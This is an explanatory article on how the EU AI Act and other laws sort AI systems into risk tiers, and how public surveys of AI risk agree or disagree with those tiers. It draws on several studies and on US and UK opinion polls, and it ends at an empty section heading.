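# When public risk perception and regulatory risk tiers disagree about AI

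## How regulators sort AI by risk and how surveys measure concern

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence (AI) rarely apply the same rules to every use of it. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, bans some uses, allows others only if companies meet mandatory requirements, requires only disclosure for a third group, and leaves most systems to voluntary codes. These levels are risk tiers, legal categories that set the duties on an AI system according to how risky lawmakers consider it.

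Pollsters and academics have surveyed the public about many of the same systems. Their surveys measure perceived risk, which is how risky people say something is. Regulators aim to work from assessed risk, an expert or official estimate of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. The two can differ, and people disagree about what regulators should do when they do. Some think the tiers should follow assessed risk regardless of the polls. Others would let public perception help set the tiers. A third group sees public worry mainly as a matter of trust, which regulators must address even if they leave the tiers unchanged.

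### What the AI Act means by risk

*Article 3* of the AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines risk as the combination of the probability that a harm occurs and the severity of that harm. ERA's *Risk*, a glossary entry from the EU's railway agency, gives a nearly identical definition from the general product safety regulation of 2023. The AI Act applies the definition to more than physical injury, though. A wrongly refused loan or a discriminatory hiring decision also counts as harm, because the Act protects fundamental rights alongside health and safety. The Act doesn't provide a method for calculating the combination of probability and severity.

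To find its system's tier, a company checks the system against lists of uses to which the legislature has already assigned a risk level, so it never has to calculate the risk itself. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's executive, only a system's intended purpose determines whether it matches an entry on the main high-risk list, regardless of whether a human makes the final decision.

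### From a system to its tier

A company might train exam-grading software on thousands of essays that teachers have already marked, then sell it to schools, where it proposes a mark for each new essay.

The Act's risk tiers apply only to AI systems, which it defines roughly as software that infers from its input how to produce an output. The essay grader meets this definition, but a program that compares ticks on a multiple-choice sheet with a fixed answer key probably does not, in which case the Act would not apply to it.

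Much then depends on how the company describes its product. The intended purpose is the use that the provider (the developer that puts the system on the market) sets out in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, the assessment is based on the whole presentation, so forbidding exam grading in the terms of service would not help a company whose advertisements show teachers grading exams with its product. A school that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to grade exams may itself acquire a provider's duties.

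Article 5 contains the prohibited tier. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview page, lists nine banned practices:

- harmful manipulation and deception
- harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities
- social scoring, which rates people on their general conduct
- assessing or predicting the risk that an individual will commit a crime
- untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases
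- emotion recognition in workplaces and schools
- biometric categorisation to deduce certain protected characteristics
- live remote biometric identification by police in public places
- generating child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added the last of these bans to the original eight, with effect from 2 December 2026. Several of the bans have exceptions, and most systems that fall under an exception are in the high-risk tier.

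Exam grading is not on the list. But if the company added a camera that infers from students' faces whether they are anxious, the Act would ban its use in a school, except for medical or safety reasons. In a shop, the same camera would normally be high-risk but lawful under the Act, so the same technology can fall into different tiers depending on where it is used.

A system can become high-risk by two routes. The product-safety route applies only if the system is a product, or a safety component of a product, that certain EU safety laws already cover, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product before sale. The Commission gives the example of AI in robot-assisted surgery. The grader is not part of any such product, so this route does not apply to it.

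The other route is Annex III, which Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces as amended to July 2026. It covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice together with elections. Only the uses it names within each area are high-risk. One of them is evaluating learning outcomes, which includes the exam grader even though it only proposes marks and a teacher signs them off.

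Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm. A system qualifies if it meets any one of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task; it improves the result of work a human has already completed; it detects patterns or deviations in past decisions without replacing or influencing them unless a human properly reviews the matter; or it does preparatory work for an assessment. The provider decides whether its own system qualifies. According to the European Commission, there is no separate test of the system's actual risk, so a system that meets a condition may count as posing no significant risk even though some risks remain. Under the draft guidelines, however, providers should read the conditions narrowly. A system that profiles people, meaning that it evaluates personal aspects such as their performance or behaviour from their data, can never use the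 exemption. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database, and authorities can overrule and fine a provider that has misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

The essay grader meets none of the four conditions, because it supplies the substance of the judgement. Similar systems get different results, as shown in the examples below from the European Commission's page of worked cases, *Education and vocational training*.

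| What the software does | Treatment under Annex III | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proposes marks for exams that count towards a final grade | High-risk | Evaluates learning outcomes |
| Averages marks that teachers have already given | Exempt | Narrow procedural task |
| Checks a teacher's exam paper for ambiguous wording | Exempt | Improves completed human work |
| Flags a teacher whose marking departs from earlier patterns | Exempt | Detects deviations; a human reviews them |
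| Watches students during an online exam for signs of cheating | High-risk | Monitors behaviour during tests |
| Confirms or rejects a human invigilator's suspicion of cheating | Exempt | Improves completed human work |
| Checks homework for plagiarism | Not on the list | No test is under way |
| Corrects a person learning a language alone | Not on the list | No school requires it and no certificate follows |

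Both cheating detectors analyse a student's behaviour for signs of misconduct, but their classification depends on whether a human was already suspicious. The exemption is also in tension with the rule on profiling, because a report that a student's behaviour is consistent with cheating closely resembles an evaluation of that behaviour. A student taking the exam or a person answering a survey would have trouble telling the two systems apart.

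So the grader is high-risk, and its maker may sell it only after meeting certain requirements. *High-risk AI systems*, a summary by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists among these requirements a risk management system covering the product's whole life, quality criteria for the training data, and technical documentation. Human oversight is also compulsory. These requirements do not apply to the grader yet, because the 2026 amendments moved the start date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027.

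Transparency duties come from Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026 apart from a short deferral for some watermarking. Chatbots must let people know they are dealing with a machine. According to a client alert from the law firm Paul, Weiss, the duties also include marking synthetic content and disclosing deepfakes, emotion recognition and some AI-written text on matters of public interest. These duties apply in addition to the high-risk ones, so if the exam grader had a chat window where students could query their marks, its maker would have to meet both sets. The familiar pyramid, with each system on exactly one level, is therefore a simplification.

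Everything else falls into the minimal-risk tier and carries no mandatory requirements under the tier system. The European Commission (2025) repeats an estimate that 85 per cent of AI systems would fall into this tier. The estimate dates from the drafting of the Commission's 2021 proposal, before chatbots came into mass use, so it is a poor guide to the share today.

### How the list can change

The Commission can add uses to Annex III, or modify those already there, by delegated act, a rule it adopts under powers given to it by the legislature. It reviews the list every year. Under Article 7, a new use must belong to one of the eight existing areas and pose at least as much risk as systems already on the list. The Commission can remove a system only if it no longer poses significant risk and its removal does not lower the overall level of protection.

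Article 7 lists criteria that the Commission must consider when judging the risk. They include how widely people use the system, what data it processes, how autonomously it acts, how severe the harm could be and how many people it could reach. The Commission must also consider whether those affected can opt out, whether they are in a weak position relative to whoever runs the system, whether anyone can reverse the outcome, what benefits the system brings and what protection existing law gives.

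Public opinion is not one of the eleven criteria. The closest is a criterion about harm that a system has already caused, which also covers "significant concerns in relation to the likelihood of such harm". The text lists reports and documented allegations to national authorities as examples of evidence for such concerns, along with "other reports, as appropriate". A campaigner could argue that a good survey is one of those other reports. The argument would be stronger for a survey about the likelihood of a particular harm than for one about general unease with AI, but either survey would still bear on only one of the eleven criteria.

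The limit to eight areas probably matters more. The Commission cannot add a use outside those areas by delegated act, however strongly people feel about it. Adding one requires new legislation, as does any change to the list of bans.

### Models, and two other designs

General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, do not fit a scheme based on intended purpose, because their makers design them for almost any use. The Act covers them in a separate chapter. According to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, the law regulates systems by the risks they pose and models by their capabilities.

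The most capable general-purpose models are classed as models "with systemic risk", which the European Commission explains as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models of the day. Under *Article 51* of the Act, a model belongs in this category if it has "high impact capabilities", and the law presumes that it does once its training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (ten million billion billion). The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, and it can adjust the threshold as technology changes. An exam grader built on such a model falls under both sets of rules, with the model's developer responsible for the model and the grader's provider responsible for the grader. This complicates any comparison with surveys, because someone who rates the danger of a popular chatbot is rating a system that may have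 few obligations beyond disclosure but may run on a model in the Act's most demanding category for models.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, has no tier of banned uses. Its main category is "high-impact" AI, which covers systems that may significantly affect or endanger life, physical safety or basic rights and that operate in a listed field such as energy, health care, transport, hiring or lending. The list includes the assessment of pupils up to the end of secondary school, so the exam grader would probably count as high-impact in a school, while a university's version would have to qualify under another heading. A company that is unsure can ask the science ministry to confirm whether its system is high-impact.

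Colorado's 2024 law, since repealed, classified an AI system as high-risk if it made, or was a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision." The law defined this as a decision with a material legal or similarly significant effect on a person's access to education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services, or on the cost or terms of these. An AI system that graded university entrance exams would very likely have met that test, but one that marked weekly spelling quizzes probably would not have.

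### What a survey question measures

Surveys about AI use several kinds of question, and they differ in how well the answers can stand beside a legal tier.

The broadest survey question is how concerned people are about the growing use of AI in daily life. Repeating it in the same words every year tracks changes in mood quite well. But it doesn't specify a system, so one respondent may be thinking of deepfakes and another of a film about robots, and the answers don't correspond to any regulatory risk tier.

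Asking people to rate the risk of a named use comes much closer to how regulators assign tiers. Respondents read a short description, such as "software that grades school exams", and rate it from 1 to 7. The researcher then averages the answers for each system, which ranks the systems and shows how far apart their ratings are. The ratings depend heavily on the description. If it does not mention whether the mark counts towards a final grade, it leaves out a fact that can decide the tier. Respondents also interpret risk differently. Some think of likelihood, some think of severity, and some simply dislike the system. Asking about likelihood and severity separately gets nearer to the legal definition but makes the questionnaire longer. Averages can also hide differences that matter to a regulator. An average of 4 may mean that everyone chose 4 or that half chose 1 and half chose 7.

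Survey questions about support for regulation measure policy preferences, which depend only partly on perceived risk, although the possible answers (ban it, restrict it, leave it alone) resemble the law's own options. A person may think a use of AI is dangerous and still oppose new rules because they distrust the government or believe existing law is enough. Another may want rules for all AI without finding most of it risky.

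In a ranking of harms, respondents order a list that might include job losses, false information and loss of privacy, or pick the few that worry them most. They have to choose between harms, whereas on a rating scale they can call everything very risky. But a ranking doesn't show how much more one harm worries people than another, and it misses any harm the researcher left off the list. The Act sorts AI mainly by use rather than by harm, so someone has to decide which tier, if any, deals with "false information" before comparing the ranking with the tiers.

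### Three forms of disagreement

Public and legal sorting can differ in order, in spacing or in coverage.

Disagreement in order means that the public and the law rank the same systems differently. It would occur if people rated a companion chatbot, for which the Act requires little more than disclosure, as riskier than exam-grading software. It can only arise between systems in different tiers, because the Act does not rank systems within a tier. For example, it classes both exam graders and AI lie detectors for the police as high-risk.

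In a disagreement in spacing, the public and regulators rank the systems in the same order, but the public sees much smaller or larger differences between them than regulators do. People might rate social scoring only half a point above exam grading on a seven-point scale, although the law bans social scoring and permits exam grading. Such claims need some caution because the tiers have no numerical distances. Whether half a point is "too small" depends on how much riskier one assumes a banned system is than a permitted one.

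Disagreement in coverage arises when the public worries about a harm for which the law has no tier, or when the law bans or burdens something that few people worry about. Unemployment is an example of the first case. The Act regulates software that helps to hire and dismiss workers, but has no tier for software that makes their jobs unnecessary. A study that only asks people to rate systems from the Act's own lists would miss such worries. To find them, researchers need to ask an open question or use a list of harms compiled independently of the law.

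## How people rate the same AI systems that the law ranks

In *Do Citizens Agree with the EU AI Act?*, Lima, Gil Gasiola and colleagues (2026) asked people in Germany, France, Spain and the United States to rate 48 AI systems, then compared the ratings with each system's tier under the Act. They analysed 1,413 responses, roughly 350 from each country.

### Forty-eight systems and thirteen risks

The researchers drew up a list of 158 possible systems. Two researchers with a background in law assigned each one to a tier and dropped any whose tier was unclear. The final list has 10 prohibited systems, 26 high-risk ones and 12 minimal-risk ones. It covers all eight of the Act's original bans but has no separate transparency tier, so the study counts a chatbot for small talk as minimal-risk despite its disclosure duty.

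Each participant read the Act's definitions of "AI system" and "risk" and had to pass a comprehension question on each. They then saw four of the 48 systems, drawn at random and shown one at a time. Every description was a single line in the style of Annex III, such as "An AI system intended to be used to summarize books".

For each system, participants rated how much risk it posed to 13 things that EU law protects, from 0 (no risk at all) through 3 (moderate risk) to 6 (extreme risk). Ten were individual rights, among them health, safety, data protection, equal treatment, a fair trial and liberty. The other three were democracy, the rule of law and the environment. The questionnaire used everyday language for all 13 because many of the 100 people in a pilot had taken "rule of law" to mean a set of rules. Participants then chose whether the system should be banned, "regulated in some way"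 or not regulated. For the last of their four systems, they also rated how important ten of the Act's requirements were.

This produced 5,652 assessments, or about 118 per system.

### Small gaps between the tiers

Participants saw moderate risk nearly everywhere. Average ratings across all 48 systems ranged from 2.57 for the environment to 3.76 for data protection. The tiers were less than one point apart on all 13 scales. Lima and colleagues had reasoned that if people judged as the Act does, prohibited systems would score around 6, high-risk systems between 3 and 5, and minimal-risk systems between 0 and 2. The published figures imply that the minimal-risk systems, which include book summarisers and film recommenders, averaged about 3.6 for data protection.

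The table shows the gaps, in points, for eight of the 13 scales. An asterisk marks a gap that is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

| Risk to | High-risk above minimal-risk | Prohibited above high-risk | Prohibited above minimal-risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liberty | 0.40* | 0.27* | 0.67* |
| Equal treatment | 0.45* | 0.20 | 0.65* |
| Rule of law | 0.40* | 0.17 | 0.58* |
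| Democracy | 0.23 | 0.27* | 0.50* |
| Data protection | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.35* |
| Health | 0.33* | −0.02 | 0.31* |
| Environment | 0.16* | 0.00 | 0.16* |
| Intellectual property | −0.03 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Participants clearly separated all three tiers only on the liberty scale. On most other scales, they rated minimal-risk systems lower than the rest but did not reliably distinguish between systems the Act bans and those it permits under conditions.

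People's average ratings still mostly put the tiers in the same order as the law, so at the level of whole tiers the disagreement is about how far apart they are. On 11 of the 13 scales, the averages rise from minimal-risk to high-risk to prohibited systems. The other two scales, health and intellectual property, have reversals of 0.03 points or less.

The liberty scale has the largest gap relative to the spread of the ratings. Its effect size, Cohen's d, is 0.58, which means that the average for prohibited systems lies 0.58 standard deviations above the average for minimal-risk ones. An easier way to picture this is to draw one rating of a prohibited system and one of a minimal-risk system at random, and ask how often the prohibited system gets the higher rating. If both sets of ratings follow normal distributions with the same spread, the difference between the two draws has a mean of d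 and a standard deviation of √2, so the probability is

Φ(0.58 / √2) = Φ(0.41) ≈ 0.66,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The prohibited system comes out ahead about 66 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if people saw no difference at all. For health, where d is 0.29, the figure is 58 per cent. A gap of four points, the least that the researchers' benchmark would lead one to expect, would push it above 99 per cent.

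Even 66 per cent may be too high. A gap of 0.67 points and a d of 0.58 imply a standard deviation of about 1.16 points, which is narrow for a seven-point scale. This is probably the spread left after the statistical model removed each participant's general tendency to rate high or low. If so, the 66 per cent applies to two ratings by the same person. The figure would be somewhat lower for ratings by two different people, who also differ in how harshly they rate everything.

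The pattern barely changed from country to country, though participants in Germany and the US rated the systems as slightly less risky than participants in France and Spain did.

### Regulate everything, ban almost nothing

The answers on regulation varied even less across tiers than the risk ratings did. These are the shares for each tier, calculated from Lima and colleagues' published regression results.

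| Tier under the AI Act | Ban it | Regulate it in some way | Do not regulate it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimal-risk | 8.5% | 80.9% | 10.6% |
| High-risk | 13.6% | 80.2% | 6.2% |
| Prohibited | 17.6% | 77.0% | 5.4% |

Participants were about twice as likely to want a ban on a prohibited system as on a minimal-risk one, so their views partly matched the legal tiers. But for all 48 systems, most participants wanted regulation short of a ban. No system came near majority support for a ban, though about one in four participants supported one for a few of the prohibited systems. One of these systems alters a person's face in a political advertisement to influence voters, and another identifies people's political orientation from their appearance and behaviour to target such advertisements.

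People who saw more risk were only slightly more likely to want a ban. In the study's regression, the strongest predictor was perceived risk to equal treatment, and each extra point on that scale went with about two percentage points more support for a ban. Adding up all 13 coefficients suggests that even someone who gave a system the maximum score on every scale would have only about a one-in-three chance of wanting it banned.

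The tiers also had little effect on which rules people thought important. All ten requirements scored between 4.05 (human oversight) and 4.58 (accuracy, robustness and safety) on a scale from 0 to 6. Participants rated a few of them, such as record-keeping, about a third of a point higher for high-risk systems than for minimal-risk ones. Lima and colleagues suggest that these answers may show support for minimum rules covering all AI.

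### Why order can agree while spacing does not

A rank correlation is a common way to compare two rankings. It is 1 when they match exactly, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. It uses only the order of the systems, so it doesn't measure disagreement about how far apart they are. The invented example below has five systems, with tiers numbered 3 for prohibited, 2 for high-risk and 1 for minimal-risk, and two publics who rate the systems from 0 to 6.

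| Invented system | Tier | Public A | Public B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V | 3 | 3.4 | 5.8 |
| W | 2 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| X | 2 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Y | 1 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Z | 1 | 2.9 | 0.6 |

Calculating the correlation means replacing each number with its rank and giving tied systems the average of the ranks they share. The tiers become 5, 3.5, 3.5, 1.5 and 1.5, and the ratings of both publics become 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The correlation is 9/√90, or about 0.95, for both A and B. It is below 1 only because the law ties some systems that the public rates differently, and it is the highest correlation that five distinct ratings can have with these tiers.

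Yet the two publics would advise a legislator very differently. Public B sees one system as close to intolerable and two as close to harmless, which fits a law that bans some systems and places no duties on others. Public A's ratings span half a point, so someone who shares them might reasonably ask why V is illegal and Z is unregulated.

Sampling error could also easily change Public A's order. Suppose that about 118 people rate each system, as in the real study, and that their ratings have a standard deviation of 1.6 points. Each average then has a standard error of about 0.15, so the gaps of 0.1 or 0.2 between neighbouring systems could easily be due to chance. If V's average were 3.1 instead of 3.4, the correlation would drop from 0.95 to 0.63. The same error would not change Public B's order. An error that large is unusual for any one system, but a survey of 48 systems would typically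 have two or three. When ratings are as close together as they are in Lima and colleagues' data, a ranking of individual systems would therefore be quite noisy, even if the averages for whole tiers are reliable.

### How far the questionnaire explains the flatness

Lima and colleagues suggest that people recognise that AI is risky but may not differentiate between systems. Several features of their questionnaire could also have produced some of this pattern.

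The short descriptions may partly explain why the ratings varied so little. "An AI system intended to be used to grade students' written exams" leaves out whether a teacher checks the marks, how often the software errs and whether a student can appeal. The researchers acknowledge that participants may have pictured several applications for one description and rated cautiously as a result. *Annex III* is just as terse, but a lawyer reads it alongside definitions, exemptions and guidelines. *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026), a survey that had people rate scenarios as well as named categories of risk, justifies this design by citing earlier psychological research in which people judged risks differently when they had a concrete context. More detail would probably have raised some ratings and lowered others, producing more variation, rather than raising them all.

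A more serious problem is that the study's descriptions of banned practices often leave out the harm that justifies the ban. The Act prohibits AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The study represents this ban with a system that infers a person's income level to show targeted political advertising, which would not meet the Act's test unless it caused or was likely to cause such harm. Another prohibited system tracks pedestrians in real time "to prevent pickpocketing in a public park", a description that includes a benefit but doesn't mention the police. The researchers left out the harm on purpose because mentioning it would nudge people towards a ban. But lawmakers considered the harm when they wrote the bans, so they and the participants were to some extent judging different things. The low support for prohibition is therefore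 weak evidence that people would oppose the bans as the Act defines them.

The middle option, "regulated in some way", covers everything from a label on a chatbot to a licensing regime so strict that hardly anyone could comply, yet the researchers treat it as equivalent to the high-risk tier. Someone who only wants a small-talk chatbot to say that it is a machine would have to choose this option and would be counted as disagreeing with the Act, although the Act requires exactly that. The option also appeals to people without a firm view because it sits between two extremes. The 81 per cent support for regulating minimal-risk systems is therefore hard to interpret. It shows that few people want such systems left entirely alone, but not that four in five want them to carry the duties of a high-risk system. The ratings of the ten requirements are better evidence on that point, though participants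 could call every requirement important without having to choose between them.

Participants also had little opportunity to compare systems, because each saw only four drawn at random from 48. Only about 36 per cent would have seen at least one system from each tier, and roughly 38 per cent would have seen no prohibited system. Some systems in different tiers differ by only a few words. Estimating for the police whether a person will commit a crime is high-risk if the estimate is based on criminal records and prohibited if it is based on personality. Inferring emotions is in one tier in a shopping mall and another in a classroom. Only about seven or eight of the 1,413 participants would have seen both systems in any given pair. A person who rates a book summariser 3 for data protection, without knowing that police profiling is also on the list, hasn't said that the two are equally dangerous.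 Other survey methods would require participants to make such comparisons.

The 13 scales may also have narrowed the differences between tiers. A ban can rest on a threat to one or two rights. AI that guesses people's sexual orientation for advertisers endangers privacy and equal treatment, but there is no obvious reason it would endanger the environment more than a music recommender. Even a well-informed expert would rate the tiers similarly on some scales. No experts filled in the same questionnaire, so nobody knows how much further apart their ratings would have been. The researchers add that participants may have struggled to tell so many abstract rights apart.

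These problems don't fully explain the flat ratings. Many of the bans protect rights such as liberty and equal treatment, yet even on those rights the prohibited systems scored only about two thirds of a point above the minimal-risk ones. Participants had also passed comprehension and attention checks, and the results were similar in four countries and three survey languages besides English. The sample came from commercial online panels with quotas for age and gender, so it doesn't perfectly represent each country. About a fifth of participants, and nearly a third in Spain, reported training or work related to computing. That alone seems unlikely to have produced flat ratings everywhere.

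### Lorry drivers and chatbots in Austria

Averages for whole tiers can hide reversals between particular systems. Kröll, Fleiß and colleagues looked for such differences by surveying a representative sample of the Austrian population for *AI risk perceptions and the effect of AI Act Safeguards*, published in *Computer Law & Security Review* in August 2026. According to *Gewinn und Gefahr*, the University of Graz's news report on the study, the law's assessment of some applications differs markedly from the public's.

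Stefan Thalmann, who co-wrote the study, gave two examples in the University of Graz's English-language report. Software that detects fatigue in lorry drivers intervenes directly in driving and processes sensitive biometric data, so EU law imposes strict safeguards on it. The people surveyed cared more about its benefits for road safety, and Thalmann said they saw the legal requirements as excessive. Customer-service chatbots fall into a low risk tier because they don't ask for sensitive data or intrude on private life, but people worried about data protection, manipulation and false information when they had to use one.

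If people find the chatbot more worrying than the fatigue detector, they reverse the law's order, but Lima and colleagues' tier averages would not show this. The lorry example also shows that people may not separate risk from benefit. The Act's definition of risk leaves benefits out, and a life saved on the motorway doesn't reduce the risk that a system misuses a driver's biometric data. Someone answering a survey may be asking whether the system is worth having, in which case the answer doesn't measure perceived risk alone. That question is sensible, and the Commission must also weigh benefits when it considers adding a use to the high-risk list.

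Kröll and colleagues also examined whether the Act's safeguards change how people see AI. The university reports that additional protective measures hardly persuade people who regard the technology as particularly risky. This complicates the case for the high-risk tier, which is based on the idea that mandatory requirements can reduce a serious risk to an acceptable level. The safeguards might still work as intended, since a risk management system can make exam-grading software more accurate without convincing people who already distrusted it. But regulators should not expect additional requirements to reassure the people who are most worried.

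Thalmann also reports that people familiar with technology are better at assessing AI risks. This finding needs more caution because it depends on having a correct answer to compare their assessments with. If that answer is the Act's classification, the finding can't show whether the classification or the public is closer to the actual risk.

### Two legal tasks with the same score

German respondents gave almost the same score to two uses of AI from different tiers, but their written answers show that they saw differences between them. For *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 488 people in Germany in June 2025, with quotas for age, gender and education. Respondents read a story about a dispute between a tenant and a landlord. Both sides use generative AI to learn about their rights, fail to agree and go to court, where another AI tool mediates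 without a human judge.

The researchers read the Act as imposing at most transparency duties on AI for legal advice to citizens, and as classifying AI for legal mediation as high-risk. Respondents rated their agreement that the benefits of each use outweigh the risks on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.29 for advice and 3.28 for mediation. Unlike most participants in the four-country study, these respondents saw both uses and could have scored them differently.

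Their reasons differed, however. When Kieslich and colleagues asked in open questions what could go wrong, respondents most often named errors by the AI for both uses. For legal advice, the next most common worry was the data behind the answer, for example that the system might not know the applicable law. For mediation, it was the absence of a human who could understand the people involved. The benefits respondents named most often were help in drafting documents and understanding one's options for legal advice, and saved time for mediation. Some respondents wanted a judge to keep the final decision. Others argued that AI can never replace a judge, a position that the researchers connect with moving such systems into the prohibited tier.

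People may give two AI systems the same score even when they see differences between them. This is partly because the question asked about the balance of benefit and risk, so a use with modest risks and modest benefits can score the same as one where both are large. The story may also have made the scores more similar. It concerned a rental dispute, which several respondents described as a simple case, and they might have distinguished more sharply between the two tasks if the AI had been deciding custody of a child. The study covers one country and two tasks, so it doesn't show how often equal scores conceal different reasons, but it gives grounds to doubt that the flat ratings in the four-country study reflect indifference.

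The best predictor of a respondent's score was a general belief that AI makes fair and trustworthy recommendations. Confidence in the German legal system, self-rated knowledge of AI and frequency of AI use made no detectable difference. All the predictors together explained only about 11 per cent of the variation, but the result suggests that some people rate AI in general and give roughly the same score to whichever use they are asked about. Such people would make the ratings of different systems more alike in any survey that covers many of them.

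### What citizens told the Commission in 2020

Before it drafted the Act, the European Commission published a white paper in February 2020 that proposed mandatory requirements for high-risk AI only, and it held an open consultation on the proposal until June. The Commission's *Public consultation on the AI White Paper* (2020) reports that 39 per cent of the citizens who responded agreed with limiting new compulsory requirements to high-risk applications, compared with 55 per cent of business and industry respondents and 63 per cent of large companies.

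These figures fit the later surveys, in which people wanted rules for low-tier systems too. But the remaining 61 per cent of citizens did not all oppose the limit, because respondents could also answer "other" or "no opinion", as about a quarter of them did. The report is also inconsistent about the overall result. In its text, 43 per cent favour the limit and 31 per cent are doubtful, but its chart labels 42.5 per cent "no" and 30.6 per cent "yes". The text is probably right, since 43 per cent lies between the figures for citizens and business and 31 per cent would lie below both.

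A bigger difficulty is that the respondents chose to take part rather than being sampled. Eucrim's *Commission*, a notice published at the time on a European criminal-law site, reported that the Commission had invited all citizens, member states and interested organisations to comment. The consultation received 1,215 contributions, of which 406 came from citizens, by Lima and colleagues' count. Citizens who had heard about a policy paper on AI and cared enough to fill in a long questionnaire are likely to know more and feel more strongly about the subject than other citizens, and weighting by age or country cannot correct for that. Companies and trade associations that respond to consultations are just as unrepresentative of business as a whole.

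Lima and colleagues object that the questions presented the risk-based approach as the only option, for example by asking whether respondents agreed with the white paper's method of identifying high-risk applications. That would tend to produce agreement, so the 39 per cent might have been lower with neutral wording. Only 449 of the 1,215 respondents gave an answer about the method, and 59 per cent of those supported it.

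The consultation's figures on facial recognition and similar technology suggest how much self-selection can affect results. Among citizens who responded, 55 per cent wanted to ban remote biometric identification in public places, compared with 4 per cent of businesses and 4 per cent of public authorities. In the four-country survey six years later, support for banning each prohibited system, including the one that tracks pedestrians in a park, was far below 55 per cent. The wording accounts for some of the gap, since the European Commission's report equates the technology with "biometric mass surveillance" and the survey question mentioned preventing pickpocketing. The rest may reflect who chose to answer more than any change in European opinion.

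## Public worries that the tiers leave out or treat lightly

National polls cover harms such as unemployment or loss of human control rather than the systems listed in the AI Act, so they can reveal worries that match no tier. American pollsters ran several of these polls in autumn 2026, and a few British surveys include similar questions.

### Human control, misuse and jobs

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a survey of 2,140 American adults from 24 to 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. In it, 64 per cent said AI technology in the US is developing too fast, rather than too slowly or at about the right pace. About eight in ten said keeping AI under human control should be extremely or very important in the government's approach to AI, and about as many said this of protecting workers. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans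 think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that most people also gave high importance to limiting environmental harm and to economic growth, but only about half said the same of innovation. These ratings concern government priorities, so someone could rate human control highly without expecting to lose it.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of American adults released on 30 September, asked more directly how concerned people were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In it, 38 per cent said they were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned. Public warnings about rogue AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) preceded the poll and may have raised the figures. But in Britain, YouGov had already found in December 2025 that 75 per cent of people were concerned AI could threaten humanity.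 Its *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* describes a further rise in worry after a week of warnings in September 2026.

In March, 70 per cent of respondents to the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) expected AI to decrease the number of job opportunities, up from 56 per cent in April 2025, and 7 per cent expected an increase. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Pew Research Center, 2026), which drew on a June survey of 3,488 American adults, reported that worry about job loss was growing. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 78 per cent said AI companies were trying to encourage AI's use to replace human workers, although 68 per cent also said the companies were trying to make people's tasks easier.

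British workers have similar concerns. King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds* reports that 69 per cent are worried about the economic impact of AI job losses. In *Mass unemployment, civil unrest*, Desmarais (2026) reported for Euronews that the survey covered more than 4,500 people, including students, employers and the general public.

*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) reviews survey literature, mainly from North America and Europe. It found that most people did not expect AI to replace them in the next few years, but they generally thought it more likely to raise unemployment than to lower it. A lawmaker who wanted to respond to the worry about unemployment would therefore have to look beyond protecting individual employees.

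### Which worry comes first

The high percentages above say little about order, but three American surveys made people choose.

Quinnipiac asked which concerned people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. Misuse by humans concerned 52 per cent more, and autonomous agents 33 per cent. *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI*, by the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, reports that when voters were asked to choose between economic disruption and AI falling out of human control, they leaned towards economic disruption as what worried them more.

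*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the left-leaning polling project Navigator Research, reports an October poll in which people picked their top two concerns from a list. Safety and security came first with 44 per cent, followed by the economy and society with 35 per cent each. If everyone picked two, the shares add up to 200 per cent, which leaves about 86 points for the other options.

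Navigator's safety option combined cyberattacks, scams and dangerous weapons with AI threatening humanity, so people afraid of voice-cloning scams and people afraid of extinction would both have chosen it. Its results seem to contradict the think tank's, but the two are consistent if loss of control worries fewer people than misuse does and somewhat fewer than economic harm does. It is unclear whether misuse or job loss worries more people, because no survey here compares the two on their own. Dreksler and colleagues warn that results depend heavily on question framing, and a regulator who quoted only one of these polls could justify quite different priorities depending on which one it chose.

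YouGov used an AI interviewer to question people in the UK in open conversation, without a list of answers to choose from. Of those interviewed, 32 per cent raised misuse and harms, and 26 per cent raised ethics, fairness and social impact. One man described criminals imitating a child's voice to deceive a parent. Software also described the topics, so the exact shares deserve less weight than the kinds of worry people volunteered.

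AI also remains a mid-ranking political issue. In Navigator's October survey, 21 per cent put it among the five issues the president and Congress should focus on, three times the share in December 2025. AI ranked level with crime and taxes in the October survey, but 61 per cent chose inflation and the cost of living.

### Where party and country matter

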